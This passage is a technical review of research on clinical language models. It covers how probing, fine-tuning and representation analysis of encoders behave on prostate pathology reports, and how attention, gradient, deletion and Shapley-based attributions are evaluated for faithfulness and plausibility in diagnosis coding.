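| Model | Fine-tuned, primary Gleason | Fine-tuned, four-task average | Probe, primary Gleason | Probe, four-task average |
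|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.858 (0.16) | 0.924 | 0.371 (0.04) | 0.493 |
| TNLR | 0.763 (0.18) | 0.913 | 0.271 (0.01) | 0.378 |
| BioBERT | 0.933 (0.04) | 0.950 | 0.340 (0.04) | 0.477 |
| Clinical BioBERT | 0.959 (0.03) | 0.959 | 0.341 (0.03) | 0.487 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.770 (0.12) | 0.913 | 0.387 (0.01) | 0.494 |
| Random BERT | – | – | 0.339 (0.06) | 0.421 |

PubMedBERT has the top probing score, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that its pre-trained hidden states contain the most useful information for these reports. But it leads BERT by only 0.001, and the standard deviations on individual tasks range from 0.01 to 0.05 for both models. The probing results are therefore no reason to prefer PubMedBERT to BERT, which had no medical pre-training.

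Four of the five pre-trained models beat random BERT on average, but most of their advantage comes from margin status (0.666 to 0.689, against 0.529) and the secondary Gleason grade. On the primary grade, BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT score almost exactly the same as random BERT. TNLR, the fifth, scores below random BERT on average, and its 0.271 on the primary grade is barely above the 0.267 that a classifier would get by always answering "3".

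Probing rank did not predict fine-tuned rank either. PubMedBERT ranked first under probing but tied with TNLR for last after fine-tuning, while Clinical BioBERT rose from third to first. The rank correlation across the five models is about −0.1. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a hospital that chose its encoder by these probing scores would have picked one of the two weakest after fine-tuning.

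The choice of hidden state probably explains part of this. The probe used only the final layer's classification token, and pre-training does little to make a model store a Gleason digit there. The model can still store the digit at the digit's own position in the text, and fine-tuning can teach the model to retrieve it. Clinical BioBERT's increase from 0.341 to 0.959 on the primary grade suggests that this happened. Probing other layers and tokens might have ranked the models differently.

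### About nine test reports

The fine-tuned averages differ mainly because of the primary Gleason task, and without it they are nearly equal. TNLR and PubMedBERT, which tie for last when the task is included, have the highest averages without it (0.963 and 0.961), followed by Clinical BioBERT (0.959), BioBERT (0.955) and BERT (0.947).

In the primary Gleason task, only about nine of the roughly 315 test reports have grade 5, but those nine determine a third of the macro-F1. PubMedBERT classified 67% of them correctly, so it missed about three per run. Hsu and colleagues conclude that PubMedBERT overfits to minority classes, while models that combine general and medical pre-training resist this.

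Missed grade-5 reports cannot explain the low F1 scores of BERT and TNLR, since both models classified every grade-5 report correctly. Their scores probably reflect false alarms, in which the model assigns grade 5 to a lower-grade report. For example, a model that finds all nine grade-5 reports but also assigns grade 5 to ten grade-4 reports has a precision of 9/19 on grade 5, which lowers an otherwise perfect macro-F1 to about 0.86. PubMedBERT's low score reflects missed cases of the most aggressive grade. The F1 score does not distinguish between these two kinds of error, although the difference would matter to a hospital.

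Overfitting is still a plausible account of PubMedBERT's errors. The training set has only about 60 grade-5 reports, and Hsu and colleagues sampled rare grades more often to compensate. If the sampling weights made all grades equally common, each grade-5 report came up about 22 times as often as each grade-3 report, which makes memorisation easy. But three runs and about nine test reports are too few to show that PubMedBERT's pre-training text made it more prone to overfitting than the other encoders. Repeating the experiment over many different splits of the data would be a better test.

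### The check on MedNLI

Hsu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MedNLI, a public dataset for classifying whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They drew subsets of 6,990 examples with different class balances and fine-tuned PubMedBERT and Clinical BioBERT on them.

With balanced classes, PubMedBERT was clearly more accurate than Clinical BioBERT (0.83 against 0.73). With the 39/53/8 split of the secondary Gleason task, the two were about equal (0.70 and 0.71). With the 67/30/3 split of the primary task, Clinical BioBERT was more accurate (0.76 against 0.71). Hsu and colleagues say that this corroborates the pathology result, because PubMedBERT could not classify one of the minority classes well.

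The accuracies for each class in the 67/30/3 subset support this only in part:

| Class | Share of examples | PubMedBERT | Clinical BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 67% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Entailment | 30% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Neutral | 3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both models failed almost completely on the 3% class, the counterpart of Gleason grade 5. Clinical BioBERT's advantage came from the 30% class, whose counterpart in the pathology task PubMedBERT had classified well (0.92). The MedNLI results therefore suggest that PubMedBERT loses more from imbalance, but they do not reproduce the specific failure on the rarest class, nor are they evidence that Clinical BioBERT can handle such a class.

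The overall accuracies also don't match the table. Weighting each class by its share gives 0.64 for PubMedBERT and 0.72 for Clinical BioBERT, compared with the reported 0.71 and 0.76. Clinical BioBERT scores higher either way, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

### How far fine-tuning moved the hidden states

The RSA step compares each encoder with its own fine-tuned version. For each task, Hsu and colleagues sampled 1,000 reports at random and took the classification token's hidden state at every layer, before and after fine-tuning. They then computed the Euclidean distance between each pair of reports in both versions and correlated the two sets of distances. Using cosine similarity instead gave much the same results.

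Fine-tuning hardly changed the layers near the input in any of the five models. Changes began in the middle layers and grew towards the output, as in most studies of fine-tuning. Clinical BioBERT changed least on average and TNLR most. Hsu and colleagues suggest that Clinical BioBERT needed less change because its pre-training text was closest to the pathology reports.

Their own measure of closeness contradicts this. They use perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better and has a minimum of 1. PubMedBERT has the lowest value (1.103), followed by Clinical BioBERT (1.110), BERT (1.111), BioBERT (1.113) and TNLR (1.115). By this measure, PubMedBERT's pre-training was closest to the reports, yet its hidden states changed more than Clinical BioBERT's. PubMedBERT's perplexity is also hard to compare with that of the other four models, because PubMedBERT splits text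 into different tokens.

An encoder could change a lot during fine-tuning and still perform well. TNLR changed most and had the best average on the three tasks other than the primary Gleason grade. PubMedBERT and BioBERT both changed moderately, but after fine-tuning they scored 0.770 and 0.933 on the primary Gleason grade. Hsu and colleagues do not report an RSA score between two fine-tuning runs of the same encoder, so some of the differences between encoders could come from the random seed.

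### Plots over 25 checkpoints

RSA shows how much a layer changed but not whether the change helped separate the labels. To find out, Hsu and colleagues saved the hidden states of the classification token at 25 checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each layer and checkpoint, they reduced the hidden states to their first two principal components and plotted each report as a point, coloured by its label. When a model has learned the task, the points form a separate cluster for each label.

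The clusters tended to appear in the layers where RSA found the largest changes, which suggests that the changes helped the encoders perform the task. On the primary Gleason task, the three encoders with medical pre-training began to separate the grades at around epoch 6, while BERT and TNLR began at around epoch 9. Clinical BioBERT needed the fewest layers and epochs to separate them well. TNLR separated the rare grade 5 from layer 4 and the common grades 3 and 4 only from layer 7. The other encoders separated the common grades first.

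PubMedBERT's plots provide the most direct evidence of overfitting. The grades overlapped in the plots of the test reports but not in those of the training reports, as expected if the model had memorised its training examples.

Hsu and colleagues judged separation from the plots and did not measure it, so the difference between epochs 6 and 9 is approximate. The comparison also includes three medical encoders but only two general ones, and one of those, TNLR, also differs in its training objective and attention mechanism. A plot of two components can also hide a grade that separates along the third. Scoring the separation at every checkpoint, for instance with a simple classifier tested on held-out reports, and repeating this for several seeds would strengthen the analysis.

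### Two components and the reports between clusters

After fine-tuning, the first two principal components of the final layer's 768-dimensional hidden states explained about 95% of the variance on average. Hsu and colleagues rebuilt the hidden states by adding components from smallest to largest, measuring performance at each step. Performance rose sharply when they added the last two. They call this concentration of variance sparsification, but it means that the hidden states lie close to a plane, and their individual numbers need not be zero.

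Training on three labels should produce roughly this collapse. A softmax over three classes depends only on the differences between their scores, and two directions are enough to determine those differences. The collapse is therefore a sign that fine-tuning worked, and it provides little evidence about medical knowledge. After the collapse, distances in the final layer mostly reflect which label's cluster a report belongs to, so a low RSA score there mainly shows that the pre-trained model did not already arrange the reports by label.

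The plane makes unusual reports easy to find. Hsu and colleagues could not simply group nearby points, because the first component often has a much larger scale than the second and would dominate the distances. They instead:

1. divided the training reports into two or three intervals along the first component, depending on the number of labels
2. divided them into one or three intervals along the second component
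3. combined the intervals into rectangles and kept the two or three with the most reports, one for each label
4. treated every report outside those rectangles as an outlier.

With three intervals on each axis, for example, there are nine rectangles, and the method keeps the three that contain the most reports. It ignores the labels at this stage. A report labelled 3 in the middle of the grade-4 cluster falls inside a kept rectangle, so the method does not flag it, even though its label may be wrong. The method mostly flags reports that the model placed between the clusters.

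### What the urologist found

Hsu and colleagues showed the outliers to a urologist and asked whether each would be hard for a person to classify, and why. The urologist's answers fell into five groups. Some reports had the wrong label. Some contradicted themselves, such as by giving two different primary grades. Others required the reader to combine several findings, such as separate scores for five tumour nodules. Some lacked the relevant information or had been cut off before they entered the database. Finally, some were borderline and needed interpretation, such as a report that gave a total score of 7, leaving the reader to work out that it meant 3 + 4.

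| Kind of difficult report | BERT | TNLR | BioBERT | Clinical BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contradictory statements | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Several findings to combine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing or cut-off information | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Borderline | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The counts do not support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that encoders with medical pre-training reveal a more diverse set of difficult reports than a general one. TNLR, a general encoder, found all five kinds of difficult report, while BioBERT, which has medical pre-training, found only two kinds and flagged the fewest reports. Clinical BioBERT and PubMedBERT did flag more reports with missing information (eight, against two for the other three encoders together), but such small numbers could easily change with another training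 run.

The review also lacks a comparison group. The urologist did not review a random sample of ordinary reports, so we cannot tell whether the outliers were harder than average. Hsu and colleagues do not give the total number of outliers for each encoder, so we also cannot calculate what share of them the urologist found difficult. PubMedBERT may have the largest number of difficult reports only because it had the most outliers. Since only one urologist reviewed the reports, we do not know how often another would have agreed.

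Hsu and colleagues chose training reports to have enough data for reliable components, and they acknowledge that this limits what the analysis shows about new reports. Training reports are the right ones to examine when cleaning up labels, because errors there affect what the model learns. They are poorly suited to predicting where a deployed model will fail, since a model can memorise a difficult training report and place it neatly in a cluster. All the reports also come from one hospital and one type of operation, and another hospital's template might produce different clusters and different kinds of outlier.

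### Later uses of the data and a larger parallel

SUFO seems to have no independent replication. One would be feasible, because Kefeli and Tatonetti publicly released a ClinicalBERT that they fine-tuned to extract primary Gleason grades. Hsu and colleagues mention this model but had no time to include it.

Some of the same researchers used the pathology reports again to study how BERT finds the grade. In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour. Each component was an attention head at a particular token position. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out a layer's attention step. The method splits a head's output into its average over many reports and the deviation from that average, then calculates how much the deviation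 contributes to later heads and to the prediction.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The circuit of 30 heads retained 46.0% of the full model's score for the correct grade. Path patching, an older method that measures each head's effect by altering its output and rerunning the model, found a circuit of 18 heads that retained 41.9%. Random sets of heads retained about 1%, so both methods clearly found components that matter. The difference between the two methods is harder to interpret because the circuits differ in size, and in both cases more than half of the score depends on heads outside the circuit.

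The heads also attended to different words. Those in layers 10 and 11 focused on words and symbols that often appear near a grade, such as "score", "pattern" and "+", while digits became prominent only in layers 7 to 9. This fits a task of finding a number in a template. This work has had little follow-up in medicine. The revised paper, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), evaluated the method on three standard non-medical tasks instead.

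In a larger study that parallels the outlier review, *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network, an older type of model, on 1.04 million pathology reports from cancer registries in Louisiana and Kentucky. The network can decline to answer, and it had to decline 79% of the reports to reach 97% accuracy on tumour type.

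To find out why, Dhaubhadel and colleagues scored how much each word contributed to a prediction and applied principal component analysis to the scores from about 13,000 reports each for lung and breast cancer. They traced the errors to wrong labels, missing information, conflicting evidence and overlapping categories. Three of the four match the urologist's list, which suggests that such problems are common in pathology data beyond UCSF. Registries have another source of label errors because they give every report about a tumour the same label, even if that label was based on a different document.

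Their plots also show where wrong labels tend to be. Among lung cancer reports, many apparent errors lay in the densest part of the predicted class, because the text contained evidence only for that class. SUFO's rectangles would enclose reports like these. A hospital using the method to find labelling errors should therefore also check reports well inside another label's cluster.

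## Attributing a prediction to words in the clinical note

There are several ways to calculate attributions, such as the word scores that Dhaubhadel and colleagues used on pathology reports. Two methods can give opposite answers for the same model and note. A medical coder reviewing a suggested diagnosis code wants to see the passage that led to it, so it matters which method is right and how to tell.

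### How each method scores a word

Below, f is the output to explain, such as the predicted probability of death or of one diagnosis code.

Attention weights are the cheapest scores because the model computes them anyway. In diagnosis coding, they usually come from a final attention layer with separate weights for every code. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, used this design in a model named CAML. For a given code, the weight on position n is

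α(n) = exp(h(n)·u) / Σ exp(h(m)·u)

where h(n) is the hidden state at position n, u is a vector the model learns for that code, and the sum runs over all positions m. The model averages the hidden states with these weights and computes the code's probability from the result. To treat α(n) as the score of word n, one has to assume that h(n) mostly carries information about word n. Encoders mix information across the text, so this may well be false.

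A common gradient method multiplies each number in a token's input vector x by its gradient and takes the length of the result:

score = ‖x ⊙ ∂f/∂x‖

This assumes that the effect of a tiny change is a good guide to the effect of the whole word. Since a length is never negative, this version also does not distinguish words that raise the probability from words that lower it.

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average along a path. The researcher picks a baseline b, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in small steps from the baseline to the real note:

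score = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x at [b + t(x − b)] dt

All tokens move together as t goes from 0 to 1. The scores add up to f(note) − f(baseline), so each one is a share of that difference. In practice, a sum over perhaps 50 steps approximates the integral.

Deletion, the most direct method, scores a word as f(note) − f(note without the word).

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the note, deletes a random set of words from each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output, f, from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original note. Each word's coefficient is its attribution score. This works if the words' effects are roughly additive near the original note.

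SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the words to an empty note one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much f rises when each word arrives:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and n is the number of words. Calculating the values exactly requires evaluating f for all 2ⁿ sets of words, so a version called KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of sets.

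### A risk score that needs only one of two words

Suppose a model's risk score for opioid overdose is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where x₁ is 1 if the note contains "naloxone" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "Narcan", a brand name for the same drug. Either word is enough for the maximum score. An invented note contains both.

The gradient is zero for both words, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 and a slightly smaller sum would still give a risk of 1. Deleting either "naloxone" or "Narcan" alone also changes nothing, because the other word is still there. A researcher using either method would conclude that neither word matters, although deleting both reduces the risk to 0.

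Integrated gradients starts from a note with neither word and follows the path (t, t), where the risk is min(1, 2t). The gradient is 1 for each word until t reaches 0.5 and zero afterwards, so each word scores 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5, because each word raises the risk by 1 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added second.

LIME's scores depend on the weight it gives each version of the note. If the four possible versions (both words, either one, neither) have equal weight, each word scores 0.5. If the original, which has both words, has a weight of 1, each version with one word 0.5, and the version with neither 0.1, each word scores 0.2.

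Zero is the correct value for how much the prediction would change without one word. The value 0.5 is a word's share of the credit for the whole prediction, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the risk would halve without "naloxone". This kind of redundancy is common because real notes often repeat a finding in the history, the hospital course and the discharge diagnoses. The output of a real model also flattens out in a similar way when the probability is close to 1. Taking gradients of the score before the model converts it into a probability helps with this flattening but not with the redundancy.

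### The cost on a long note

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) used discharge summaries that averaged about 1,700 tokens and 15 codes. The table below estimates the computation needed for a summary of that size. A forward run computes the probabilities of all codes at once, while a backward run computes the gradients for one code.

| Method | Score for each of the two words | Runs for 1,700 tokens and 15 codes |
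|---|---|---|
| Attention | Depends on the learned weights | 1 forward |
| Input × gradient | 0 | 1 forward, 15 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 0.5 | 50 forward, 750 backward |
| Deletion of single tokens | 0 | 1,701 forward |
| LIME | 0.5 or less | Usually thousands forward |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | Usually thousands forward |

An exact Shapley calculation would need 2¹⁷⁰⁰ runs, a number with 512 digits. Sampled versions still have to estimate 1,700 coefficients, which takes at least 1,700 runs unless the researcher adds further assumptions. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, consider LIME and KernelSHAP unsuitable for diagnosis coding because they require so much computation. Deleting whole sentences instead of tokens makes all the deletion-based methods practical, and a coder may only need to find the relevant sentence.

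### Baselines, word pieces and chunks

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and no choice is neutral. A vector of zeros is not a word, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. An encoder trained to fill in masked words has at least processed mask tokens, but not a text made up entirely of them. If the baseline were an ordinary note containing "Narcan", the example model would give it a risk of 1, and integrated gradients would give both words a score of 0. A paper that reports these scores should therefore name the baseline and ideally show that a second one gives similar results.

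Deleting words raises the same problem. Removing "no" from "no sign of overdose" reverses the meaning instead of making the sentence neutral, so the resulting score measures the effect of the new sentence.

When a word is split into several pieces, summing the pieces' scores is reasonable with integrated gradients and Shapley values, which are designed to add up. Summing gradient lengths, as in the score above, tends to favour words split into many pieces. Using the score of the highest-scoring piece avoids this. A deletion test should remove all of a word's pieces at once, because a model can often recover "hypertension" from "hyper".

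Beckh and colleagues found that splitting words into tokens causes visible errors. The capitalized word "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" was split into nine tokens, and neither of the two models they examined identified the relevant ones. A display that highlights single tokens may show a coder only the "pirin" of "aspirin". They suggest highlighting whole words and, if capitals are common, converting them to lowercase beforehand.

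Coding models often split a summary into chunks to fit an encoder's length limit. PLM-ICD, which is widely used, encodes each chunk separately and then applies the per-code attention layer to all the hidden states together. A word in one chunk cannot affect the hidden states of another. If the heading "Family history" ends one chunk and "colon cancer" starts the next, the model may code the cancer as the patient's own. An accurate attribution would then highlight "colon cancer", which would baffle a coder who can see the heading.

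Some systems instead predict from each chunk and keep the highest probability. The gradient is then zero for every word in the other chunks, even if one of those chunks would have led to the same prediction. CAML cuts a document off after 2,500 tokens, so later words get no score.

### Testing faithfulness and plausibility

No one can look up the correct attribution for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two most common tests of faithfulness in 2020. Let r be the words an explanation marks as important:

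comprehensiveness = f(note) − f(note without r)

sufficiency = f(note) − f(r alone)

Faithful explanations should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should lower the prediction. They should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to produce nearly the same prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better. Li and colleagues use a variant that replaces f with the model's accuracy over a whole test set.

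In the two-word example, an explanation that marks only "naloxone" scores 0 on both tests, which is perfect sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness. Marking both words raises comprehensiveness to 1. An explanation therefore scores better overall if it lists every redundant mention, which a busy coder may not want.

Both tests also give the model unusual text. A discharge summary cut to five words is unlike anything in the training data, and the output might change for that reason alone. Removing the same number of random words gives a useful comparison. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

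The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists another test of faithfulness, which is whether similar texts get similar explanations. *DARE* (2023) found that small edits to biomedical texts could change the attributions considerably, and that training designed to prevent this reduced its measure of fragility by 40 to 60%. Fragile explanations are not necessarily unfaithful, however, because if an edit changes how the model reaches its prediction, a faithful explanation has to change too.

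Measuring plausibility requires human judgement. Experts usually mark the evidence in each note, and the words that the explanation highlights are then compared with theirs using precision, recall and F1. Some scores count a word only if it is in the position the expert marked, while position-independent scores accept the same word elsewhere in the note. Position-independent scores are fairer when a note mentions hypertension four times and the expert marked it once, but they can also count false matches, such as "hr" meaning hour when the expert marked "hr" meaning heart rate.

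Diagnosis coding suits these tests because coders have to justify each code from the record, so there is usually a passage that supports it. Attributions for predictions of death are much harder to check. An expert can say which findings are worrying, but no passage establishes that a patient will die within 30 days.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights should not count as explanations. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word after another, with an attention layer on top. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) summarises their finding that attention weights did not necessarily correlate strongly with gradient scores. Jain and Wallace also found different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.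 They reasoned that attention does not explain a model's answer if the model could have attended to entirely different words and given the same answer.

For example, suppose the drug names "naloxone" and "Narcan" have the same hidden state h, and the model divides its attention between them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.9h + 0.1h = h, and swapping the weights also gives h. The output is the same for any split, so a display that highlights only "naloxone" is misleading.

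In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and changed each weight as if it were independent. A trained model might never produce the alternative weights, so their existence is weak evidence about the model itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand for a single explanation, arguing that attention can still be one of several when different sets of weights are compatible with the same prediction.

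I find the reply convincing on the first point. Attention's lack of correlation with gradients is also weak evidence against it, because gradients can be wrong, as they are for the two drug names. But the reply does not show that attention is faithful in any particular model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

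Researchers have since tried to make attention more faithful, for example by making the weights sparser or by taking the size of the hidden states into account. *Order in the Court* (2021) reviews these attempts and cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other scoring methods already exist. One reason is that attention weights require no extra computation. Experiments on coding models can settle whether they are good enough for diagnosis coding.

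### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues ran the best-known early test. Their model, CAML, is a convolutional network rather than a pre-trained language model, but its attention layer became the standard design in this field. They took 100 codes that models had predicted for MIMIC-III discharge summaries and used four methods to extract the most important four-word passage for each code, with five words of context on either side. A physician who did not know which method had produced each passage marked those that adequately explained the code and could rate some as highly informative.

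| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention finds meaningful explanations, but a test like this cannot establish faithfulness. The method in the second row searches the note for words that resemble the code's description and never uses the coding model, yet the physician rated its passages about as highly as CAML's. Evidently, an explanation can satisfy a doctor without containing any information about the model. The method did have a slight advantage, because the test left out the cases in which no passage resembled the description, about 12% of all note-code pairs.

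*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) applied the dispute over attention to a variant of CAML. Distillation may avoid this dispute. A simple model is trained to imitate a complex one's predictions, and its weights serve as the explanation. Those weights are faithful to the simple model, but they explain the complex model only as well as the simple one imitates it. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans Annotate Medical Codes?*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that attention highlighted better evidence than a distilled model. They also concluded that a system more accurate than human coders still needed professional coders to work with it.

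### Evidence marked by professional coders

Asking a doctor to rate every new method is slow and makes results hard to compare. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) addresses these problems with a reusable test set. Professional coders went through MIMIC-III records, assigned codes and marked the words that supported each code.

| | Inpatient coding | Professional-fee coding |
|---|---|---|
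| Records | 302 | 52 |
| Marked passages | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Instruction | Mark enough evidence to justify the code | Mark all the evidence |
| Agreement before discussion (Krippendorff's α) | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after discussion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which uses MDACE to evaluate a coding system built from several language-model agents, cites the values measured after discussion as a sign of quality. High agreement was almost guaranteed at that stage, because the coders had reviewed each other's work and a supervisor had settled the remaining disputes. The values from before discussion are a better guide to how far two experts agree independently, though they come from only three records per team, and some of the disagreement came from coders marking the same finding in different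 places. A model whose highlights match MDACE imperfectly may therefore be doing about as well as a second coder.

Cheng and colleagues also tested explanations on the discharge summaries. Attention weights from an ordinary convolutional coding model matched the evidence coders had marked with an F1 of 36.2%, or 47.7% if position did not matter. Training the model's attention to match the marked evidence in 181 records raised the two scores to 43.0% and 56.8% without changing coding accuracy much. In a sample of 50 cases, this model extracted 30 of 33 single-token passages exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it might highlight only "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease".

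Another limitation of MDACE is that its coders worked from scratch under current rules, and their inpatient codes included only 45% of those originally in MIMIC. Li and colleagues found that PLM-ICD's precision on the eight codes it predicted most confidently fell from 78% on the usual test data to 55% on MDACE. Studies that use MDACE therefore often test explanations for codes that the model did not predict.

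### Explanations without evidence labels

Marking evidence is expensive, and each new code system needs its own annotations. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tried to match Cheng and colleagues' trained attention without training on marked evidence. They trained a modified PLM-ICD in five ways, with ten random seeds each, and compared attention, gradient and deletion-based methods on 61 MDACE summaries.

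Attention and gradients made different mistakes, so AttInGrad multiplies their scores. The result is high only for tokens that both methods score highly. Token masking, one of the training methods, hides about 90% of the input and trains the model to make the same predictions from the rest. The table gives the F1 for overlap with the coders' evidence, in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

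| Training | Attention | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 (5.3) | 31.6 (1.2) | 31.9 (3.2) | 41.5 (3.2) |
| Token masking | 37.0 (5.5) | 33.1 (1.4) | 33.4 (2.8) | 41.9 (3.4) |
| With marked evidence | 42.2 (3.7) | 32.0 (1.4) | 32.2 (1.7) | 43.0 (1.9) |

The paper's main claim is that AttInGrad with token masking nearly matches attention trained on marked evidence (41.9 against 42.2). Almost all of the improvement comes from AttInGrad rather than token masking, since AttInGrad scores 41.5 with ordinary training. Under ordinary training, AttInGrad also reduced the share of codes with no highlighted evidence from 21.1% to 3.0%.

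In the bottom row, training on marked evidence improved the attention scores by more than 5 points but left the gradient scores almost unchanged. Both should have improved if the model had learned to rely on better evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training mainly corrects the attention weights and does little to change the model's underlying logic. If they are right, a hospital that bought such a system would see better-looking highlights, but the model would reach its predictions in much the same way as before.

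Their analysis also gives a reason to distrust attention. The weights often fell on tokens without letters or digits, such as asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test notes but only 5.8% in the marked evidence. The larger the share of these tokens among a model's five highest-scoring tokens, the worse its attention matched the coders' evidence (a correlation of −0.89 across the ten seeds). Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, and that nothing in training determines where it does so. That would explain why attention scores vary so much between seeds. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%, still slightly below AttInGrad.

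AttInGrad was more faithful than attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It beat the gradient methods in comprehensiveness but was slightly worse in sufficiency. Edin and colleagues also report that attention trained on marked evidence had about twice the sufficiency score of their own approach (lower is better). This result deserves less weight than comparisons within one model because it compares two different models, and they themselves criticise earlier studies for comparing models on a similar measure.

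Unlike integrated gradients, the products of the two scores do not add up to the prediction, so a coder can use them to rank words but cannot read them as shares of the risk. The method also uses some labels, because Edin and colleagues set the cut-off for highlighting a token with marked evidence from 60 other summaries. Recall among the five highest-scoring tokens needs no cut-off, and the two approaches are again almost equal on that measure (45.5% against 45.3%).

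### What coders would see

Beckh and colleagues examined the AttInGrad highlights of two of these models, one trained with marked evidence and one without, for 586 cases. In roughly 80% of cases, the better model highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked, but exact matches were much rarer. In cases where nothing matched by position, two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, judged that about half of the highlights still had the same meaning as the coders' evidence. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Beckh and colleagues chose the models with the best explanation scores, while a hospital would probably choose the one that assigns codes most accurately.

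Some of the highlighted words were drug names. "Acyclovir" was highlighted as well as "shingles", and "ACE", from a class of blood-pressure drugs, as well as "hypertension". Beckh and colleagues ask whether such highlights are mistakes. A coder would not accept a prescription as proof of a diagnosis, since doctors use many drugs for more than one condition. But if the model does rely on "acyclovir" to predict shingles, a faithful explanation has to highlight it, even though this lowers the plausibility score. A hospital would want to know about such a shortcut, and an explanation method tuned to match coders' highlights could hide it.

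They also found that the models missed more codes when the explanation contained fewer words. Short explanations might therefore serve as a warning of missed codes, although nobody seems to have tested this use.

Li and colleagues built a newer test set from 150 MIMIC-IV summaries with current ICD-10 codes. It has more evidence per code than MDACE, including indirect signs such as medications. They compared attention-based explanations with passages that general language models selected when given a note and a code. On token overlap, ignoring position, Gemini 2 Flash reached an F1 of 37.3% and a Llama 3.3 model 35.0%, while PLM-ICD's attention reached 8.8%.

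The gap is real, but the study's method of selecting tokens exaggerates it. The attention explanations consisted of the 200 highest-weighted tokens for each code, while the experts marked an average of about 13. Even if all 13 were among the 200, precision would be about 7% and F1 about 12%. Edin and colleagues obtained a much higher overlap by tuning a cut-off.

Gemini's passages also do not explain why PLM-ICD predicted a code. Gemini found text that supports a given code without access to the model that had assigned it. Like the description search in the 2018 test, it can produce convincing evidence for a code that PLM-ICD predicted for an unrelated reason. That evidence may still be all a coder needs to verify a bill.

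Their faithfulness results resemble the example of the two drug names. Keeping only the 200 tokens with the most attention, 11 to 16% of the text, reduced PLM-ICD's precision by 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set. Those tokens are therefore nearly enough, at least for common codes. Yet removing them hurt PLM-ICD's performance less than that of LAAT, an older recurrent model. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training helps PLM-ICD extract relevant information from the remaining text. If so, a low comprehensiveness score may partly reflect the model's robustness to missing words rather than a flaw in the explanation.

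*Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead limits what the model can use, by filtering each note down to clinically important terms and predicting codes from those alone. The prediction cannot depend on the removed words, which is a stronger guarantee than a low attribution score. The coder still has to find out which of the remaining terms mattered.

### Answers that a model generates

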